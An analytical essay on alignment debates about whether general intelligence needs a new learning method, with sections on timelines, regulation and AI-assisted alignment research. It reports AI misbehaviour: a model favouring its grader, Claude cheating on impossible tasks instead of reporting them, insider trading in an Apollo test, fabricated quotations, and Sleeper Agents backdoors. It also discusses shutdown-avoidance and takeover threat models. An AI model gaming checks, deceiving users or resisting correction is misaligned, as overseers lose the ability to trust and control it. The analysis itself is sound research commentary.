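One of Ruthenis's critics, who had worked on a theory of how trained systems acquire values, said that a comparison is useful only if the same causes operate in both cases. An engineer can study a spring with an electrical circuit because roughly the same equations describe both. Ruthenis had inferred that general intelligence is dangerous from the way people deceive and fight each other. The critic pointed out that people also tend to care about one another and not to destroy the world. To know which of these traits an AI will share, we need to know what causes them in people and whether the same causes are present in the AI. Ruthenis later conceded that the two sides had about the same amount of evidence, since both relied on possibly invalid comparisons and theories that nobody had made rigorous.

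A shared training method is one such cause. Byrnes expects an AI that would learn from rewards, so findings about what rewards do to a system may apply to it even if findings about imitation don't. Some failures of today's models could therefore be more informative about that AI than their everyday good behaviour. Claude's ordinary decency probably comes largely from human text, which such an AI wouldn't imitate, but o3 became more inclined to please its grader during reinforcement learning.

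Some encouraging results may carry over to later models in the same way. OpenAI improved a model's conduct on most of its tests by rewarding honesty and concern for others. But all these experiments started with models that had learned from human text, and the rewards may have worked by bringing out habits the models already had. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments on systems that learned from rewards alone, even if those systems were much weaker.

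Evidence also carries over better between systems that get their competence from the same source. General intelligence might be a language model inside ordinary software that calls it repeatedly to make plans and stores its notes. Most of the competence would then still come from the model, and aligning the model would do much to align the whole system. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay expected such software to have the model judge its own plans before acting on them. If current models judge their own plans well, that is good evidence that later ones will too. It would be much weaker evidence about an AI that got nearly all its competence from its own discoveries, even if that AI began as a language model.

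Findings from today's models may not carry over to later ones, even if both share a training method and a source of competence, because size can change the result. In *Sleeper Agents*, ordinary safety training was highly effective at removing the hidden behaviour from small models. In larger models, its success depended heavily on the type of safety training and on how much the model had learned to reason about deception. A developer who had tested only small models could easily have overestimated how well safety training would work on larger ones.

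A theory that predicts how behaviour changes with model size would help researchers use today's models to learn about later ones. They could fit it to small models, record its predictions for models ten or a hundred times larger, and then train those models to check. They could test Apollo Research's prediction that more varied training tasks favour thinking about the grader in this way. Several correct predictions in a row would justify some trust in the next one, though less if the next system also learned in a new way.

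Byrnes's own theory is hard to test this way. In the discussion under Ruthenis's 2026 post, he said he found it difficult to turn his beliefs about the limits of language models into predictions about what they will or won't do. He suspects that if he had forecast in 2021 how far they would get in mathematics or hacking, he wouldn't have done very well. His clearest predictions concern extreme cases, such as a model that founds and runs a billion-dollar company alone. If today's models fall far short of these, that doesn't show whether his theory or a milder one is right.

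## Views on which a new capability changes little or helps

Byrnes thinks that how hard an AI is to align depends on how it gets its competence. Other researchers' views on the difficulty depend much less on whether language models need a new capability, and some think a new kind of AI would be easier to align. Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe whether or not a new capability is needed, while Pope expects current alignment methods to work in both cases. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that those methods are probably good enough already. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, have each proposed a new design that they consider safer.

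| | If general intelligence needs a new capability | If today's kind of training is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extremely hard | Extremely hard |
| Byrnes | Very hard, but probably solvable | Unclear at first, then very hard once the AI learns without people |
| Pope | Manageable, because current methods should adapt | Manageable |
| Garriga-Alonso | Less certain, but developers can learn from failures | Mostly solved already |
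| LeCun | Manageable with built-in objectives | Doesn't arise, because he thinks scaling language models won't be enough |
| Bengio | Easier if the new AI has no goals | Dangerous if developers keep building agents |

The table simplifies these views. The first entry for Garriga-Alonso is an inference from a general argument about learning from failures. Christiano isn't in the table because his argument is about how badly things would go if alignment failed.

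### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem from any capable mind

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI without perfect values if it could carry out a huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that had turned out to work. He is pessimistic about finding those methods in time, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

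Yudkowsky argues that developers can correct an AI only while it is too weak to stop them. The good behaviour they train into it has to last once it can overpower them, a situation it has never been in before. Building only weak AI wouldn't solve the problem, because someone else would build a dangerous one a year or two later. He therefore thinks the first group to build a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and that no AI capable of this is weak enough to be safe.

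He expects an AI's abilities to survive this change better than its good aims. An AI with a false belief about chemistry can correct it when its experiments fail, but a wrong aim won't make any experiment fail, because true beliefs are just as useful for bad aims as for good ones.

Yudkowsky also thinks that competence conflicts with corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't fetch coffee afterwards, and the same is true of nearly any other goal. He compares training an AI to accept shutdown with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn this one exception, but he expects it to break down on unfamiliar problems.

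None of these arguments depends on how developers build the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it isn't clear whether language models could advance to superintelligence, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that researchers have already overcome some of the limits people once saw in these models. Their warning is about superintelligence of any kind, and they discuss language models because this approach currently works and shows how little anyone understands about the minds that companies are growing.

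Yudkowsky had also argued in 2022 against relying on imitation. He doubted that anyone could make a very powerful system just by training it to imitate human words, because those words reveal only the surface of human thought.

The claim about aims seems the most doubtful part of this argument. Developers can correct bad aims that the world doesn't, at least when the aims affect visible behaviour. Good aims can also survive some bad training, as those of Anthropic's Hacker Opus did outside graded tasks. But nobody has tested whether good aims would survive a very large increase in ability, the change that worries Yudkowsky.

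### Why Pope expects known methods to keep working

In 2023 Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, replied to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said that the methods of the time might not lead to general intelligence, but that with so much money coming in, someone might find a method that did. Pope answered that new methods usually work well with existing alignment techniques. For example, a developer who found a better network design through evolutionary search could still train it with human feedback. The technique might need adjusting, but Pope considered that ordinary engineering.

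He also expects a new kind of AI to be less alien than Yudkowsky does. Pope thinks that, of the many learning methods researchers have tried on computers, the best ones resemble the brain because they learn mostly by prediction, with relatively little reinforcement learning. If only a few learning methods can produce a powerful mind, and developers train them all on similar human data, the results should be fairly similar. The leading models fit this description of learning better in 2023 than they do now, because developers have since added much more reinforcement learning.

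Pope rejects the usual comparison between AI training and evolution because evolution didn't train people's behaviour directly. It shaped the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and each child then had to learn almost everything afresh. He therefore sees the difference between modern people and their ancestors as like the difference between two copies of a program trained on different data, which doesn't show what one trained AI will do in a new situation. Pope says people like ice cream because they ate some and the brain's reward system responded. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy.

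Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) replied to a related essay by Pope and Nora Belrose, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes found many of their claims plausible for AI trained much like the language models of the time, but said they wouldn't apply to AI trained in a very different way. Pope and Belrose had argued, for instance, that developers can repeat an experiment exactly by resetting the AI's memory. Byrnes objected that an AI that learns all the time would be different after reading the morning newspaper. Developers could repeat the experiment on a saved copy, but that copy would differ from the AI that people were using.

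Greenblatt's view is closer to Pope's. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that training on human feedback, tools for inspecting networks and methods for controlling untrusted AI should carry over to the kind of AI Byrnes expects. He also thinks developers would probably reach it gradually, using language models as components, and would have a worse version before a fully capable one.

How well a technique carries over probably depends on why it works. Tools for inspecting networks require little beyond the network itself. Preference training, on Byrnes's account, relies on good behaviour learned in pretraining, which an AI that learned from rewards alone wouldn't have.

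### Alignment by default

Garriga-Alonso's argument, from November 2025, relies more on how language models behave. In one example, an Apollo Research experiment, a model worked as a stock trader. It learned of a coming merger from inside information, its colleagues pressured it to make money, and it bought the shares illegally. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had inferred that its employers wanted this. The model almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions strongly encouraged them.

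*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* also considers whether models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. Garriga-Alonso replies that they were also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody had seen them planning a takeover there. The essay argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, that later training easily pushes them towards the good, and that each aligned model can then help align the next.

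Some readers had a much worse impression of the models. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it apparently couldn't read, and it made up the quotations the reader was hoping for. Another reader thought this was ordinary hallucination, since an invented quotation will naturally resemble the one requested. Garriga-Alonso conceded that this kind of falsehood might be hard to remove. A third reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report the problem instead.

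This part of the case would be weaker for a new kind of AI that hadn't learned good and bad from human text, but another part doesn't depend on language models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso as saying that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. New models need so much capital that no single one will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Leike likewise expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step along with the models.

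The Hugging Face hack in 2026 fits this argument better than it fits the claim that models are nice. It was a serious failure, but people could study it and try to prevent another. If a new algorithm brought a large jump in ability without a large budget, people might not get the chance to learn from a failure like this.

### Christiano on slight niceness

In the discussion under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano disputed that a misaligned AI would almost certainly care so little about people that it would kill them all. He still thought that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that people should make a great effort to avoid one.

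People care a little about the wishes of creatures too weak to bargain with them. Christiano thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting such creatures. An AI with access to the resources of space might need only a trillionth of them to give people a good life. Humans are our only example of a mind this intelligent, so he finds it odd to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind. He thinks an AI that imitates people is more likely to have some kindness, but his argument doesn't require imitation.

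The argument is stronger if an AI's preferences are messy and come from many sources. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of including some concern for weaker creatures. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the preferences came from a single source, they would tend to include this concern together or lack it together, and the chance could be as low as 0.1%. The assumption of many sources matters a great deal because Byrnes expects no kindness at all from an AI that gets its wants from an ordinary reward function.

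Soares accepts that a trillionth could be enough if the AI used it in exactly the right way. But he thinks most ways of caring about someone's preferences would turn out badly. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful people survived. Christiano replies that anyone trying to help will normally try something else if they see that the help is unwelcome. Another participant worries that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano finds it plausible that AI might care about people in harmful ways, but says he is objecting to the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

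Soares summarised Christiano's position as starting from about even odds that an AI would have some kindness, which the peculiarities of human evolution might reduce to 10% but not to 0.1%. That estimate seems reasonable if we know nothing else about the AI. Such odds make extinction less certain, but they don't make alignment easier, because an AI that takes over and spares people is still misaligned.

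### LeCun's built-in objectives

LeCun agrees with Byrnes that language models are missing something. Before he left Meta, he said that scaling them would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. But he expects alignment to be manageable, though he says any such claim is speculative until someone has a design for human-level AI.

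An AI built to LeCun's own design predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest expected cost. One part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, measures the AI's current discomfort, somewhat like pain or hunger. Developers fix this part permanently, so the AI can't unlearn it. A second, trainable part estimates future discomfort. He suggests giving the AI drives such as curiosity, enjoyment of human company and pleasure at seeing people happy. In later talks he has called the approach objective-driven AI, with fixed guardrails that apply whatever task the AI is doing.

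In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes objects that LeCun never specifies the code for the intrinsic cost, although the AI's whole character depends on it. Some of the drives LeCun suggests could also make the AI hard to control. If it dislikes running low on power and isn't sure that people will recharge it, it has a reason to take control of its power supply. Removing that drive wouldn't solve the problem, because even wanting to design a better solar cell gives an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

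Byrnes imagines how a developer might build the social drives that are supposed to make the AI kind. Raters watch video from the AI's cameras and score, out of ten, how much the AI is around people, how much it is interacting with them, how happy those people are, how much they are praising it and how much pain they are in. The developer trains a network to predict these scores, then freezes the network and adds it to the intrinsic cost.

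Suppose the total is the first four marks minus the fifth. A pleasant lunch with colleagues might get 8, 8, 7, 2 and 1, for a total of 24. Byrnes describes a scene in which the AI has strapped people to beds and keeps them on heroin, and they are so delirious that they constantly thank it. That scene might get 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, for a total of 40. Freezing the network doesn't stop the AI from exploiting the network's mistakes. Byrnes isn't certain an AI would choose this plan, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't do something similar.

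Byrnes doesn't think kind drives are impossible to build, but he objects to leaving the question for later. He compares LeCun's paper to a plan for creating a new intelligent species that has only a few sentences on whether the species will care about people. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop all other work on such a plan until they have an answer.

### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio is much more worried than LeCun about building AI agents. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions that are too likely to cause harm.

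Byrnes's argument that open-ended discovery requires pursuing outcomes is a problem for this plan. People could avoid the problem by choosing which questions the Scientist AI works on and which ideas to keep, but research would then be slower. The Scientist AI might also be able to look for better explanations without pursuing any other goal. If it were used as a guardrail, it wouldn't need to make discoveries, but it would need to understand the plans of an AI that did.

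### Where Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky

Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, expects egregious misalignment, but he is more optimistic about finding a way to prevent it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says this is partly because he expects developers to choose an AI's innate drives directly. Evolution shaped human behaviour in two steps, first selecting drives such as hunger, which then shaped what each person came to want. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects AI to involve both steps. Byrnes himself expects only the second, which he thinks is probably better than having both.

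Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could have preferences that aren't only about outcomes. Someone who wants to be a good friend, for example, may use all their intelligence and creativity to be one. In a reply to a reader, he imagines an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to them later. If it instead wanted the person to keep power the whole time, it would presumably have to let them correct it.

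One argument against this is that an AI that cared only about outcomes would outcompete all others. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to be able to stop any rival from appearing, and thinks it could do so without caring only about outcomes. He takes more seriously the possibility that training itself will favour an AI that pursues only reward, but he blames this on behaviourist rewards, which he hopes to replace.

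The reader doubted that Yudkowsky ever said superintelligence would care only about the distant future, and Byrnes added a note that he might have misread Yudkowsky. The reader also argued that an AI may not pass on preferences about its own conduct. An AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants this too, but an AI that refuses to commit murder might build a successor that doesn't refuse. Byrnes's example of continuous control partly answers this, because wanting a person to stay in power is a preference about the world, which the AI would have a reason to pass on.

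If Byrnes is right, developers have a wider range of acceptable aims to choose from. An AI that decides the whole future by itself needs almost exactly the right values, but an AI can have less exact values if it wants to hand power to people, or to let them deliberate for a long time and accept what they decide. Byrnes admits that handing over power could still lead to a permanent dictatorship.

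### The premises that divide them

LeCun and Byrnes both think language models lack something essential, but LeCun expects alignment to be manageable and Byrnes expects catastrophe. Their main technical disagreement is about how hard it is to write a good objective. If someone found a reward function that reliably produced kindness, Byrnes would agree with LeCun much more. Yudkowsky might not, because he doubts that training an AI on an objective, however exact, will make it pursue that objective in new circumstances.

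Pope and Byrnes disagree mostly about whether alignment methods carry over from one kind of AI to another. Researchers could begin to test this now by trying the methods on systems never trained on human text.

Whether people can recover from failures probably matters even more. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment in about a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, so evidence that failures will stay recoverable would remove one of his main reasons for pessimism. Garriga-Alonso's optimism about new kinds of AI would be hard to defend if one failure could be final.

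People would also have to use whatever solution they found. In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Byrnes considers an AI takeover likely even if an easy technical solution exists. Someone might build an AI that badly wants to win a war or make money, or might think it unethical to build only obedient AI. Whether everyone else could defend themselves would depend partly on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. Byrnes thinks reasonable people can disagree about all this, but he doesn't think anyone who considered it carefully could put the risk as low as 1%.

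## How a bottleneck would change timing and preparation

People can learn from failures only if they have time to notice them and respond. If general intelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, people have at least until somebody has it. Some conclude that they needn't worry for now. Whether that is right depends on how long the wait will be and how much warning people will get as it ends.

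### How long the wait might be

A company can't order insights for next year the way it orders chips. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen suspects that several important ideas are still missing and notes that later ideas often build on earlier ones, so extra researchers can't speed up the work very much. Many of those who have joined the field are also scaling up or varying existing methods.

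When he wrote, he put the chance of general intelligence within the next 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, with a median of around 2075. He admits he has almost no idea how much understanding is missing. Byrnes usually says "probably 5 to 25 years" and points out that language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new idea is necessary, but denies that general intelligence must therefore be far away. He asks how big the new idea has to be. Sceptics such as LeCun usually accept deep learning and think the field went wrong with language models and the transformer, the network design behind them. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander's post, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before it. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule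 of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

We can derive an exact version by supposing that today is equally likely to be any point between the last such advance and the next. Let a be the number of years since the last one, and u the fraction of the whole interval that has passed. The interval is then a/u years long, and the remaining wait is longer than t years whenever u is less than a/(a + t). Since u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,

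P(still waiting after t years) = a/(a + t)

There is a 25% chance that the wait is over when this equals 3/4, which happens at t = a/3.

| Last comparable advance | a | 25% chance of the next within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

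Alexander concludes from the first two rows that even someone who expects another shift of that size should see a 25% chance of it within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in language models expect general intelligence. The third row applies the formula to an older advance on his list. He thinks the next step will be smaller than that advance, because the brain is a kind of neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to copy how it learns.

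The formula uses only one fact about AI, the date of the last comparable advance, so the answer depends heavily on which advance counts as comparable. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm. If it differs from current ones as much as multi-layer networks differed from what came before them, the formula reaches 25% at 20 years instead of 3.

The formula also estimates the wait for some advance of a given size, which may not be the one that general intelligence needs. General intelligence may need several advances, one after another. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling this with Erlang distributions, which describe how long a series of events takes. If each missing idea took nine years on average to find, there would be a 25% chance of finding one within 2.6 years, but it would take 15.5 years to reach the same chance of finding three in a row.

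Alexander considers Lindy's law an upper limit on the wait for a new method. He reasons that later discoveries may be harder, but the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will soon add to it. He also expects a new method to mature quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

But he also says that the big labs won't risk pursuing new approaches while language models keep improving. If so, most of the new researchers aren't looking for the missing idea, and their number is weak evidence of when someone will find it. He expects that once progress stalls, the labs will try proposals they already have and find one that works within a few months. That would require the right proposal to exist already, which Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen doubt.

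Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats a bottleneck as a reason to ignore the risk. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the formula that gives a 25% chance of an advance within three years also gives a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years.

### How sudden the change might be

Even after a long wait, superintelligence could arrive with very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results of a new kind of AI to superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the figure at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the transition would take two years at most, and that a single training run might complete it within a week.

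He also thinks that about one consumer gaming graphics card could train an AI of this kind from scratch and run it with human-level ability and speed. Training would then take a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so training this AI would take about 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would finish in 23 days, which roughly fits his guess that training to an adult human level would take a couple of weeks.

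His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a simple core, and he takes the human cortex as evidence. Another is that the new AI wouldn't imitate human text, the shortcut that made language models useful so quickly. Without it, the AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess, and would look unimpressive next to language models until it was nearly as capable as a person. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle able to stop it from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from getting that far. Once it reached that point, developers could make it bigger and faster, or run many copies that shared what they learned.

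Progress would be slow only if some obstacle were hard to remove, and Byrnes can't think of one. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 neuroscience papers. He therefore expects a sudden change even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

A commenter on the essay argues that the change would be more gradual. The commenter says the ideas behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but turning them into today's models took years of research. Developers would have a weaker version of the new method before the full one. They could make it useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, by combining it with language models or training it on human text as well. The commenter expects the first version to be inefficient and to run on a huge cluster of chips. The commenter also expects someone to have a system that automates large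 parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

The commenter also disputes the AlphaZero example. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI that matches top human experts, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gap would take about 38,000 times as much computing.

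Even a 38,000-fold increase in computing power might not take long if the first version ran on a single gaming card, because the largest companies already have enough chips. If the first version filled a data centre, developers would have to build more data centres or improve the algorithm, which would give people time to see what was coming. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how efficient the first working version will be. New methods usually start out inefficient, which supports the commenter's view. But Byrnes expects the method to spend years as an obscure research topic, so he could reply that developers will have improved its efficiency during that time.

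Byrnes doubts that a few intermediate steps would make much difference. Even if mediocre human-level AI had spread around the world for five years, a far more capable AI could still appear and outcompete or overpower it. He thinks the steps would have to be much smaller than he considers plausible in order to help. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, expects more gradual change. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, he told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, because changes in farming, law, finance and transport mattered too. His argument is a good reason to expect the economy to change gradually, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can seize computers and money without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt.

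### Whether language models would find the missing piece

If language models could find the missing method themselves, the wait might be short. In *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Alberto writes that OpenAI and Anthropic believe better models with enough computing power will find any new algorithms that general intelligence needs. He calls his wider account of the labs' strategies informed speculation.

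In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company based this on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs failed. An index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant.

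Six weeks later, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the recent leap in the company's models to AI helping to improve its successors, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The two accounts may be compatible, because a real gain of 30% could easily fail a significance test after six months, and he was speaking about newer models. But he had an interest in presenting Google as a strong competitor, so the October figures are better evidence.

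Anthropic's figures show a larger effect. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The tests covered tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real gain. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

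All these figures measure progress with existing methods. Suppose half the time needed to find a new method goes into experiments and half into working out what to try. If AI made the experiments ten times faster but didn't speed up the thinking, the search would be only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant experiments would only double its speed. Google DeepMind's staff said that people still chose directions, among other things, and a search for a new method involves many such choices.

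Byrnes expects language models to help with the search much as search engines and programming libraries already do. He isn't sure he would care if they found the method on their own, because his concern is what happens afterwards. That is a fair reply about alignment, but it doesn't help predict when the method will be found. His description of the models as ordinary tools also looks less convincing since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Models that can suggest useful steps to a mathematician may be able to do the same for someone with a partial idea of how the brain learns.

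Industry predictions differ widely. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, most researchers in a Gladstone AI study expected AI to begin improving itself within 3 to 12 months, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the industry was "pretty far from the end state". The researchers and Pichai may mean different things, since AI can help improve AI long before it can do so without people.

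### Rules based on computing power

If language models lead to general intelligence, the companies that build it will need enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect. If it instead needs a different method, Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once that method was known. He thinks knowing where all the big data centres are and what they are running would then help governments only slightly.

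Computing power was already becoming a less reliable guide to ability. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed that models had improved a great deal that year, largely without bigger training runs. They thought this had important implications for governance and took it as a sign that developers would find further clever techniques.

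On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that shows what would still work. He wants a federal law to include at least five elements, which Hot Air's hostile account, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), lists in some detail. The last column of the table covers a small independent team that has found a new method.

| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on the small team |
|---|---|---|
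| Risk assessments | Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally | None, unless its model counts as a frontier model |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block dangerous ones | None, unless its model counts as a frontier model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's | None, because it isn't a frontier company |
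| Speed limit | A much more capable model can't help improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Little, if the new method is powerful without AI doing the research |
| Capability thresholds | An agency blocks models that are too capable for the safeguards they have | It might be bound by law, but the agency would have to know about it |

Whether the law would cover the new AI Byrnes expects depends on how it defines "frontier". According to Hot Air, draft legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, while laws in California and New York use 10²⁶. Byrnes's estimate for the new AI is 500 times below the lower threshold. If the first version were a thousand times less efficient than he expects, it would need 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and Anthropic's draft would cover it but the state laws would not. Lowering the threshold to 10²² would formally cover the version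 Byrnes expects, but also a great many harmless projects.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Capability thresholds suit a new method better, because the danger comes from what a system can do. But regulators can only test systems they know about, and a system that keeps learning may be below a threshold one week and above it the next. If a single training run can take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent, its developers may have nothing worth reporting until it is too late to act.

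Other proposals before the US Congress differ in the same way. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the Frontier Act would base its audits on a company's revenue and resources, which would probably exempt a small team. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Their ban would clearly apply to a small team, but it would be just as hard to enforce.

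Amodei also wants existing liability law to stay in force, so that companies have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability would apply to a team of any size and might make investors more careful, but it would be no use after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

All five elements would apply if a frontier company found the new method first, as Alexander expects. Embedded evaluators might then be especially valuable, because they could see a small internal project before it produced anything that looked dangerous. The company could also keep the method secret and use its lead to move slowly. Byrnes thinks this is the only realistic way to slow the final stage, and that it would delay that stage by months at best.

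He worries that campaigns against language models could even help the researchers he considers most dangerous. People trying to replace language models often describe their work as more controllable or robust, so they can present themselves as allies of anyone who dislikes today's AI. He sees little chance of regulating them, because they work on toy models and publish their papers and code online.

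### AI help with alignment research

Much alignment research consists of things people already know how to do, such as writing tests, training model organisms and looking for signs of deception inside a network, so the AI that Leike hopes to trust with it wouldn't need to found new sciences. An AI only as good as a competent human researcher could do a great deal of this work, because a company could run many copies.

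Suppose a company ran 10,000 copies of an AI model at human speed, day and night. Since a week has 168 hours and a person typically works 40 of them, the copies would do about 42,000 person-years of work in one year. The estimate for all AI safety research so far was 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. A bottleneck in novel reasoning might make this plan safer, since people could have many capable research assistants for years before anyone could build a superintelligence.

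Alignment may be short of ideas rather than labour, though. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody has good reason to believe that any current idea is enough to align a general intelligence. If alignment needs a new concept, whatever stops language models from inventing the next kind of AI could also stop them from inventing a way to align it. People could still supply the main idea and let the models work out the consequences, as Alpöge did with Claude on a proof. But a checker rejected every invalid step in that proof, and no program can check whether an alignment plan will work on a system nobody has built.

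Byrnes supports using language models wherever they help, but he expects little from asking the new kind of AI to align itself. An unaligned AI wouldn't care about solving the problem, so at best it would try to impress the people judging its work, and wrong alignment ideas have often impressed people. He also thinks that by the time the new AI was good enough to help, it could invent superintelligence much more easily than it could solve alignment, because inventing superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, while alignment would take difficult conceptual work.

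Language models raise a milder version of this problem. The assistants that can speed up alignment research can also speed up the search for the missing method, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to use them for the search. Amodei's speed limit could help, because it would probably include a narrow exception for safety work. Each new model might then spend its first two or three months on alignment and security before it helped to build a successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Two weeks is short for a research project, but 10,000 copies could do about 1,600 person-years of work in that time.

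### Tests now and theory early

In September 2026, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He argued that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). This makes good sense if the dangerous systems will be improved versions of today's, because developers can then test each model, fix what they find and apply the lessons to the next.

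A bottleneck would allow more time to prepare without any law requiring a delay, but testing language models would be a less useful way to use that time if the results don't carry over to the new kind of AI. The tests would still be worth doing, since companies would go on using language models for many years and the models can cause serious harm without being superintelligent. But developers would also need to prepare in other ways, because twenty years of testing only language models might leave them no better prepared for the new AI.

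Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out alignment methods, and ways to test the new AI in isolation, before that AI seems relevant to anything. If he is right about the speed of the change, they will get at most two years of warning, and few people will recognise it. He thinks researchers can start now by studying the brain, because he expects the new AI to learn in a similar way. The most useful result would be an account of how human social instincts work, exact enough to turn into a reward function.

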